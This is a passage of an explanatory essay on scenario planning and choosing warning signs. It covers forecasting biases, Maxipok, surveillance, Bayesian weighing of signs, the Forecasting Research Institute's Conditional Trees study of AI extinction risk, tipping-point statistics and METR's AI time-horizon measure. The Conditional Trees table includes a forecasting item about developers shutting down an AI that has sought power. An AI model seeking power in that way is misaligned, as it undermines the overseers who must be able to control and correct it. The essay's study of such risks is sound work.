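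By late 2026, events had contradicted the most important of these symptoms. Demand for advanced hardware had soared. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon and up to $205 billion for Alphabet. More powerful hardware had produced much more capable software. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. That also contradicts Vinge's symptom that writing software would remain a matter for software engineering, and it is hard to reconcile with a world that has given up on strong AI.

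Other symptoms are less informative. One on Vinge's list is that developers fail to build nanotechnology's general assemblers, machines that could make almost anything atom by atom. None exist yet, but that could easily be true in 2026 on the way to a singularity too. Another symptom, a disaster in a large automated system, could still happen at any time. The Age of Failed Dreams now looks much less likely than it did in 2007, and Vinge's list helps make that easy to see because he named symptoms that could turn out to be absent.

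### The Great Transition scenarios

*Great Transition*, a 2002 essay by Raskin, Banuri and other researchers on sustainable development, presents a set of scenarios with a wider scope. It describes six futures for the world, grouped in three pairs. Raskin notes in *Journey to Earthland* that other futures studies have used this structure widely.

| Type | Scenario | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
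| Conventional Worlds | Market Forces | Free markets and ingenuity are left to solve global problems |
| Conventional Worlds | Policy Reform | Governments pursue strong reforms within the existing system |
| Barbarization | Fortress World | Authoritarian elites protect themselves and control everyone else |
| Barbarization | Breakdown | Institutions collapse |
| Great Transitions | Eco-communalism | People turn to local, self-reliant communities |
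| Great Transitions | New Paradigm | A global movement builds a just and sustainable civilisation |

Twenty years later, Raskin (2022), in *Which Future Are We Living In?*, put that question to his co-authors and other sympathetic thinkers. He himself saw a mixture of all six scenarios, as he had in 2002. Market Forces was still dominant but weaker, while Policy Reform and Barbarization had gained ground. Gilberto Gallopín, one of the original authors, thought the world was stuck in Market Forces. Another original author, Hammond (2022), in *High-Tech and High-Risk*, saw Conventional Worlds with growing signs of Fortress World and Breakdown. The political theorist Diana Coole thought the world was already drifting into Fortress World, as a prelude to Breakdown. Gwendolyn Hallsmith, who works on community development, thought the answer depended on where people lived. She placed residents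 of Jackson, Mississippi, in Breakdown because flooding had left them without water, while a wealthy person in a gated community could still believe in Market Forces.

These people share most of their politics and were looking at the same two decades, so their disagreement probably comes largely from the scenarios. Raskin points out that all six stories begin with a downward spiral of conflict and disruption. The bad news since 2002 therefore fits all of them and isn't a warning sign for any in particular. Coole also complained that Fortress World covers two different situations, rich countries shutting out migrants and rich people shutting themselves away within any country. An observer can't tell whether such a scenario has arrived until someone decides which of the two it means.

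Gallopín's approach was more careful. He listed the major trends that had emerged since the group's first scenarios and marked which futures each was compatible with. Most favoured Barbarization. He thought the world was in the Market Forces scenario, but judged it the least likely by the end of the century because it can't be sustained. For steering, where the world is heading matters more than where it is, and a planner can easily assess the wrong one. It would help if each scenario included an event that should have happened by a certain date if the scenario is under way. Raskin had one such test, which was that a Great Transition needed a unified global movement, and none had appeared.

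### Why a detailed story feels likely

Writing scenarios can also distort the judgement of the people who write them. For his 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years measuring the accuracy of political experts' forecasts, had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib (2006). The experts had also raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen.

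Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises misled them more because hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for experts than for amateurs, for scenarios about change than for those about the status quo, and for more detailed scenarios. The exercises clearly made forecasts less coherent, but the evidence that they made them less accurate is limited.

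Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. Suppose Quebec has a 10% chance of seceding. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the Maritime provinces attach themselves to Ontario, and if both happen there is a 30% chance that Alberta courts the United States. The whole story has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 1.5%. But it feels more likely than secession alone, because each step seems to explain the next. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983, and another the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations break off in any future where both events happen.

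The sum of 158% has a related cause. People imagine scenarios one at a time, and while they concentrate on one, they think less about the others. Econlib quotes Tetlock as writing that it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

A planner who trusts inflated probabilities will overspend. The screening programme, for example, pays for itself only if the risk is above about 13%. If the true risk were 10% but the estimate were inflated by 58%, to 15.8%, the government would go ahead at a loss.

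If an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, scaling them down may still leave the vivid outcomes too high. Dividing estimates of 60%, 45%, 33% and 20% by 1.58, for example, gives about 38%, 28%, 21% and 13%. These add up to 100% but keep the same proportions, and the storytelling may have inflated the estimates for vivid outcomes more than those for dull ones. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock confronted his experts with their incoherent totals, the foxes made much the same mistake by moving toward the relative probabilities from the exercise, while the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates. The hedgehogs were probably closer to the right procedure. A planner can write down probabilities for the broad outcomes before anyone tells a story, include one for "none of these", and then divide each broad probability among its more specific versions. Afterwards, an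 estimate should change only if the planner can name a fact or an argument that the exercise turned up.

Training also helps. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a lesson on common biases in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. The lesson took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. The experiment didn't test whether training can undo the effects of a scenario exercise, so it's only indirect evidence here.

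Scenarios should still be detailed, because a planner needs detail to find signs and levers, as the dispute over Fortress World shows. The detail becomes harmful when someone treats it as evidence. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. That seems right for steering, with stories supplying the possibilities and a separate process supplying the probabilities. The probabilities may still be poor. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgement, statistical models and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them when the event is rare, as many disasters are.

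### Avoiding disasters or pursuing ideals

Once the scenarios are written, someone has to say which are unwanted. Agreeing on that seems easier than agreeing on what would be ideal. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should find and fight the worst evils around them rather than try to build a perfect society. People who are hungry or under attack can say so, and almost everyone agrees they need help. Nobody has a comparable way to settle which ideal society is best, so people who disagree about it tend to resort to force.

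Popper's argument is weaker for steering than for ordinary reform, because the disasters haven't happened yet, so nobody can report what they are like. But it still works for extreme cases such as human extinction, which hardly anyone wants.

Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He offers the rule as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for others. It is useful for steering because it sorts all scenarios into two groups, those with an existential catastrophe and those without, and people using it only need to ask which actions move probability from the first group to the second.

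The philosopher William MacAskill has spent much of the last two years arguing against this priority. In *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he distinguishes surviving from flourishing, and he thinks that humanity, if it survives, will probably achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and that a surviving civilisation achieves 20 units of value out of a possible 100. The expected value is 18 units. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 20, while doubling how well a surviving civilisation does would raise it to 36. The arithmetic doesn't show how to achieve that doubling, which may be much harder than reducing a particular risk.

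Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, splits the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if it does. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which is the only gain counted under Maxipok. The second part is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe.

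Their example is a strong world government. It would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the future permanently 5% worse. If a future without it is worth 100 units, removing the extinction risk is worth (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 unit and the worse future is worth 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 units. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4 units, yet someone following Maxipok would choose it. If the starting risk of extinction were above 5%, however, the world government would be the better choice on the same reasoning.

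Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, because an action could then do little good except by preventing catastrophe. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when futures fall sharply into very good and very bad ones. One argument for this division is that any decent civilisation will gradually find its way to the best future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value has a ceiling that most surviving futures would come close to. They grant that this is intuitive, and would not accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a small chance of improving on a free, happy and peaceful world of a hundred billion people. But they don't think this intuition is enough to support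 Maxipok, and they add that rival groups might divide up the future's resources, with some using their share well and others badly.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, made a good counterargument. The commenter suggested that most ways of locking in a bad arrangement with predictable effects on the far future would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, much of the disagreement is about how bad a loss must be to count as "drastic", and a permanent 5% loss would be unusual.

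The disagreement also matters less for choosing scenarios than it seems to. A planner doesn't need philosophy to treat extinction as unwanted. MacAskill's argument is a reason to also list less dramatic scenarios as unwanted, such as a peaceful world in which one country's institutions have become permanent and can't be improved. Those futures are easy to overlook because they involve no disaster.

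### Surveillance as the hard case

Some planners fear scenarios that others see as protection against disaster, and surveillance is the clearest example. Vinge put Ubiquitous Law Enforcement among his extreme futures, alongside the collapse of all computing. Bostrom's 2019 paper treated much the same capability as a possible defence. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. One change he considered was preventive policing. It would require a great deal of surveillance, because if a few people with ordinary equipment could kill millions, someone would have to notice them before they acted.

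The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that heavy-handed protection might create the people it guards against. Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death in China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. If so, surveillance both hinders such people and creates more of them. If it halves each one's chance of success but doubles their number, everyone loses their privacy and the risk is no lower.

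This mechanism is plausible enough that a scenario about protective surveillance should include it, though a novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect and many violent extremists grew up in free countries. More directly, surveillance can make one existential catastrophe less likely while making another more likely, because Forethought counts a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe. Someone following Maxipok would have to estimate both effects.

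Even people who dread this future can consider it. In Raskin's forum, the international lawyer Richard Falk called Fortress World perhaps the "safest and currently most plausible entry point" to a world governed as a whole. He found the idea distasteful and hoped American dominance might turn into something more benign.

Surveillance is probably best treated as several scenarios. Checking DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences and putting a camera in every home are both surveillance, but few people would put them in the same future. A planner can ask who is watching, what they look for, who watches them, and above all whether the public could end the arrangement. That last question separates a burdensome precaution from one that people cannot escape. Forethought proposes explicit reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties, so that they lapse unless governments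 renew them. A similar clause in a surveillance law could help keep the surveillance reversible, although a government that has become authoritarian might renew it.

### Who decides

Whoever writes the scenarios has a large say in which futures count as dangerous. In Andersson's account, Shell used its scenarios to promote a future that suited an oil company. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe something similar in the debate about AI. They compared a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will destroy humanity, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster progress and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. Andreessen counts the strict regulation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants as part of the unwanted future.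 Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story narrows the policies that people consider, toward centralised control, no regulation, and a belief that reform is futile, respectively. One text per group is a small sample, and the Distributed AI Research Institute's text leaves room for people to refuse harmful systems. Still, the comparison shows that reasonable-sounding lists of unwanted futures can differ widely.

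Experts can say what is likely to happen, but they have no special authority on how bad it would be for someone else. Even technical exercises involve such judgements. The water agency's planners counted a 20% cost overrun as failure, but low-income households might have chosen a lower figure. The people who would live with a future should therefore help decide whether it belongs on the unwanted list. If planners can't consult them, they should at least record whose judgement the list reflects.

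Scenarios can make that discussion easier. Tariq Banuri, who co-wrote the 2002 essay, valued them because people with opposed views could take each other's assumptions at face value and see where they led. Robust Decision Making has a more formal version, in which the participants set goals together, look at the model's results and then revise the goals. They don't have to agree on a forecast to agree on what to do. According to Lempert and colleagues, the process helped the water agency build support for its revised plan even among people who were dubious about climate change.

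Disagreement about values is harder to get around. MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls "viatopia". An abstract of MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, describes it as a state of society with very little existential risk, in which many moral views thrive, options remain open and people make collective decisions thoughtfully. It is an intermediate state from which society could find its own way to something better. This answers Popper's worry only in part, because people don't have to settle which ideal is right first, but some people's ideals leave no room for rival moral views.

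A planner can often find an action that people support for different reasons or to different degrees. Suppose one group thinks the unchecked spread of gene-synthesis machines would do 100 units of harm, while another thinks it would do 50. Both accept that the screening programme would cut the probability of this by six percentage points and cost 4 units. The first group expects a net gain of 2 units and the second a net loss of 1, so they disagree about the programme even though they agree on the probabilities. A smaller programme that cuts the probability by three points and costs 1.2 units would give the first group a net gain of 1.8 units and the second a gain of 0.3. The first group gives up only 0.2 units by accepting it, and the second no longer has a reason to object.

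## Choosing the signs to watch

A planner who works backward from an unwanted future usually finds far more possible signs than anyone could follow. For gene synthesis, the list might include cheaper machines, new models without screening, hobbyists who share ways to disable screening, and manufacturers who lobby against regulation. Most of these would make poor warning signs, and a few tests can rule out many of them.

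A good sign helps you tell which scenario is coming. Cheaper machines don't, because prices would probably fall whether or not screening spread. A sign's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable it is under one scenario than under the alternative. If a sign has a probability of 60% when the unwanted future is coming and 15% when it isn't, its likelihood ratio is 4. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it doesn't help you tell the scenarios apart, however alarming it looks.

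The sign must also be likely enough to appear to be worth watching for. A leaked agreement among manufacturers to abandon screening would be almost conclusive, but companies rarely write such things down. A planner who waits for one will probably learn nothing, even if the unwanted future is coming.

Signs also differ in *lead time*, the time between a sign's appearance and the last moment when a response still works. If investigators traced an outbreak to an unscreened machine, few people would still doubt the danger, but thousands of machines might already be in use. Lead time tends to conflict with separation, because evidence usually gets stronger as the event gets closer.

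People should be able to agree on whether the sign has appeared. They could much more easily settle whether any of the three largest manufacturers was selling a machine without screening at the end of 2028 than whether manufacturers were "losing interest in safety". Secrecy can also prevent agreement. Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI, and they think the companies are best placed to track it. The evaluator METR assessed this at the AI company Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have little means of checking them.

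Finally, a sign should be hard to game. If a government counts the machines that include screening and rewards their makers, some makers will add screening that a buyer can switch off in a minute. An inspector could instead buy machines at random and try to make a harmless test sequence from the forbidden list, and the easiest way for makers to pass would be to make the screening work.

### Weighing a sign with Bayes' rule

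Suppose the sign is that a major manufacturer launches a machine without screening within two years. As before, the unwanted future has a probability of 20% if the government does nothing. The sign has a probability of 60% if that future is coming and 15% if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after someone sees the sign:

P(unwanted | sign) = P(sign | unwanted) × P(unwanted) / P(sign)

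Of 1,000 imaginary cases, the unwanted future is coming in 200, and the sign appears in 120 of those. The sign also appears in 120 of the other 800, so it appears in 240 cases altogether. The unwanted future is coming in half of those 240, so seeing the sign raises its probability from 20% to 50%. The unwanted future is coming in 80 of the 760 cases without the sign, so the sign's absence lowers the probability to about 10.5%.

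The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, which is 50%.

To compare signs, a planner needs a single number for how much they can expect to learn from each one. One option is to measure uncertainty by the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. Here the variance starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It would rise to 0.25 if the sign appeared and fall to about 0.094 if it didn't. Weighted by the chances of those two results, 24% and 76%, the average is about 0.132. Checking for the sign therefore removes about 18% of the uncertainty on average, even though seeing it would leave the planner less certain than before.

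The leaked agreement, by comparison, might have a 3% chance of appearing if the unwanted future is coming and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio would be 30, and seeing it would raise the probability of that future to 88%. But it would appear in fewer than 1% of cases, so watching for it would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty on average. The less dramatic sign therefore deserves about nine times as much attention.

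The 15% matters as much as the 60%. If it were really 30%, seeing the sign would raise the probability of the unwanted future to only 33%, and if it were 5%, the probability would rise to 75%. Planners probably estimate the 15% less carefully, because they have spent weeks imagining how the unwanted future would produce the sign and much less time on innocent explanations, such as a cheap machine that can only make sequences too short to be dangerous.

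The absence of a sign is evidence only if somebody would have noticed the sign. If observers miss half of all launches, hearing of none lowers the probability only to about 16%, instead of 10.5%. That difference could change the decision, since the screening programme pays for itself at any risk above about 13%.

#### Several signs at once

Suppose a large research funder also stops requiring screening, and that this sign also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the signs are independent within each scenario, the planner can multiply the odds by 4 again, raising them from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. But the funder may have dropped the requirement because the popular new machine couldn't meet it. Then the second sign partly repeats the first, and 80% is too high.

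Long lists also produce false alarms. If a planner watches 20 independent signs, each with a 15% chance of appearing when nothing is wrong, there is a 96% chance that at least one will appear anyway, and on average three will. The planner therefore needs to count the signs that didn't appear as well as those that did, because looking only at the ones that appeared will almost always turn up some evidence for the future they fear.

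### Asking experts for signs

The most systematic attempt to find good signs by interviewing people is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. The study looked for the earlier events that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

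The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction. They then suggested events that would raise their estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen by some earlier date, such as 2030. After choosing the best one, they usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a "conditional tree", a diagram in which each branch shows how an event would change the estimate.

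Experts are rarely good at wording such events precisely, so the institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. One expert had suggested, as a warning sign, AI taking away many people's control over their own lives. The finished question listed several events that would count, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

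#### Measuring the value of a question

Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these judgements, and rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose questions for a more careful survey. They then scored each question by its *value of information*, meaning how much, on average, the answer should change a person's belief. The value of 0.75 units for a forecast of the machines' spread instead measured how much the forecast would improve a decision.

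Call the final outcome U and the earlier event c. In symbols, the measure is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new belief q is from an old belief p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate considerably. Someone who is almost certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide this score by the most that person could gain, which would come from learning the answer to U itself. The final score is the percentage of the person's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove. The unscreened machine in the gene-synthesis example would score about 16%, close to the 18% from the variance calculation.

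The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Superforecasters rated nine of the 13 above every popular question. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would appear about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

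That is encouraging, although the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Most of the 13 questions had already done well in the first round with the same superforecasters, while the researchers chose the comparison questions mainly for their popularity. People on forecasting sites also tend to pick questions that interest them, and they weren't trying to find early signs of extinction.

#### What the two groups found informative

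A separate group of 11 experts, all much more worried about AI, rated some of the same questions. On average they put the chance of extinction at about 17%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The table shows the share of each group's uncertainty that answering each question would remove. "Aligned" AI is AI that reliably acts as its developers intend.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
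| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
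| Experts judge that small groups could soon afford to make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Investment in AI is high and safety indicators are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harms, while experts also learned a lot from questions about alignment. This could reflect a real difference in how the two groups think AI might become dangerous. But only four to six experts answered each question, and no two questions differed significantly within either group after correcting for the number of comparisons.

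A single person can also determine the ranking. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That question removed 25% of this person's uncertainty. The whole group averaged 3.55%, but the other seven people averaged only about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That's reasonable for finding ideas, but a planner shouldn't spend much money based on the order of this list.

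Experts also found the questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative than those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% for the later questions and 0.63% for the 2030 ones (p = .043). If they are right, much of the useful evidence may arrive late. The superforecasters' favourite sign, AI killing a million people, would also come too late for a planner to prevent a disaster.

The researchers also asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of four leading events. If all four happened, their estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that value. Multiplying the average increases from the four individual questions would give a factor of more than 1,400, which would push the probability far above 100%. Outliers inflate some of those averages, but the signs also overlap a great deal, so a planner who uses several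 should ask forecasters about them in combination.

#### Belief, cause and response

These scores measure how people expect to change their minds, but nobody knows whether those changes would be justified. Research on forecasting accuracy mostly covers questions resolved within two years, and there is little evidence about conditional forecasts over any time span. Several forecasters also initially made the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman had found, rating the combination of extinction and some earlier event as more likely than extinction alone.

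McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, or ask the experts whether they were, so causing or preventing a high-scoring event won't necessarily change the outcome. Suppressing an alarming event could even increase the danger, if the event would have prompted people to act.

Will Aldred, a reader, raised this last point on the Effective Altruism Forum when the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study there. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if it didn't. Aldred agreed that such an event would be evidence of more dangerous AI, but thought it might also alarm politicians and the public enough to reduce the risk. The institute replied that the sample was tiny and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful response. In another of the institute's projects, where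 the warning involved large numbers of deaths or great damage, the worried participants expected the warning to reduce the risk of catastrophe, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

A likelihood ratio can depend on what people do after they see the sign. If a sign reliably prompts effective action, disasters will seldom follow it, and it will look harmless in the records. A planner can avoid much of this confusion by estimating the ratio on the assumption that nobody responds, as in the gene-synthesis example, and estimating the effect of a response separately.

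In August 2024 the public forecasting site Metaculus let anyone forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative signs and four conditional pairs, as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) explains. There seems to be no published comparison of these forecasts with the original ones yet. A better test begins in 2030, when the earliest questions in the final trees are due to be settled. Researchers can then ask the original forecasters to estimate the extinction risk again and see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.

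The process also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future users write only one or two questions per interview. They noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and wondered whether raising the minimum probability above 10% would help. The arithmetic for the leaked agreement suggests that it would.

### Signs of an approaching tipping point

Experts can only suggest signs they have thought of. Some scientists have looked instead for statistical signs that might work in many different systems, even when no one knows in detail how each system might fail. The best-known is *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point.

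A system approaching a tipping point is like a ball in a bowl that is getting shallower. If someone nudges the ball, it rolls back to the bottom, but it returns more slowly as the bowl flattens because the force that brings it back gets weaker. At the tipping point that force disappears, and the ball can roll away for good. An observer who can't see the bowl can still measure how long the ball takes to return.

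A simple equation shows what to look for in a series of measurements. Let x be the distance from the normal state:

x(next) = a × x(now) + shock

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. When a is 0.5, a disturbance of 10 units shrinks to about 1.3 after three steps. When a is 0.9, about 7.3 units remain. As a rises, each measurement looks more like the previous one, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The system also recovers less before the next shock, so the disturbances pile up. If the shocks are independent and have variance s², the variance of x is s² / (1 − a²), which roughly quadruples as a goes from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the shocks are no larger.

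Researchers can look for rising autocorrelation and rising variance together, because larger shocks would raise the variance but not the autocorrelation. Longer-lasting shocks, however, can raise both even when no tipping point is nearby.

#### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools and sinks before flowing back south at depth. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rain belts would shift. Scientists have measured the whole flow continuously at one latitude only since 2004, which is too short a record to look for early warning signs of a collapse. To look further back, they use stand-ins such as the surface temperature of the ocean south of Greenland.

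In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported signs of critical slowing down in several such records. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated the trend and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence range from 2025 to 2095.

Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and two colleagues replied in 2024 that this method can't give a reliable date. The calculation assumes that the system approaches its tipping point in a particular, steady way, that one patch of ocean represents the whole circulation, and that the old temperature records are good enough. When they varied the data and assumptions, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

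The quality of old records matters because improvements in instruments can make a system appear to be losing stability when it isn't. Suppose the true autocorrelation is always 0.8, but random measurement error makes up half of the variance in the early records. Those records will show an autocorrelation of 0.4. As instruments improve, the measured figure will rise toward 0.8, even though the ocean hasn't changed. Methods for filling gaps in the data can create similar false trends.

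Ben-Yami and Boers had themselves found in 2023 that the slowing in the North Atlantic remained statistically significant after they allowed for such problems. The sign may therefore be real even though the date isn't reliable. It's a reason to take the possibility of a collapse more seriously, but it's almost no help in estimating how much time is left.

#### Why it may not work for people and technology

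Critical slowing down works best in a system that fluctuates around a stable state while slow pressure pushes it toward a threshold. New technologies rarely have a stable state. Sales of gene-synthesis machines, for example, might grow every year, with no normal level to return to after a shock. A planner could subtract the trend and study what is left, but the result would depend heavily on which trend they chose.

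Many social changes also start with a single large event, such as an invention, an election or an invasion. In the picture, something knocks the ball out of a bowl that is still deep, so there may be no slowing beforehand. And the method needs hundreds of comparable measurements, but a planner may have only twelve annual figures, from an industry whose products changed completely over those twelve years.

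People also respond to what they see. News that a bank is recovering slowly from small withdrawals could start the kind of run that Merton described.

The method is more promising for parts of society that return to normal after a disturbance. Someone could record how long hospitals take to clear a backlog after each winter, or how long a port takes to recover from each storm. A steady increase in recovery time would be worth investigating whatever its cause. For a new technology, signs specific to one scenario will usually be better.

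### When a system outgrows its measure

A carefully chosen sign can still stop working after a few years. The most common reason in AI is *saturation*, which happens when systems get nearly everything right on a test, so it can no longer measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR's *time horizon* has lasted longer because METR has kept rebuilding it.

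METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and draws a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. (The AI may finish much faster than that.)

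*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to the 27 hours mentioned earlier.

The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). They work well for distinguishing a model with a one-hour time horizon from one with a four-hour horizon, but poorly for 20 hours versus 60, because both models succeed at nearly every task. The estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time then depends on a handful of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence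 interval from 5 to 66 hours.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and tested recent models on the new set, but kept the old results for models released before 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a long-run doubling time of 196 days with either set. A planner who has to replace a measure should also compare results from the old and new versions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a jump in the numbers comes from the system or from the new measure.

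The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on those that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Rebuilding a test gets more expensive as its tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, then after a year a test with 32-hour tasks will need tasks of more than 300 hours. A planner who adopts such a measure should budget for its replacements from the start.

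#### How precise the measure is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

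A factor of 2.3 could turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress. For a planner who wants to know when AI will pass a certain level on these tasks, the rate of growth matters more than the exact horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

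Precision wouldn't make the tasks representative, however. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them, that none involves working with others, and that mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also thinks the sample of people was too small and was biased, and concludes that the measure is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace a large share of workers.

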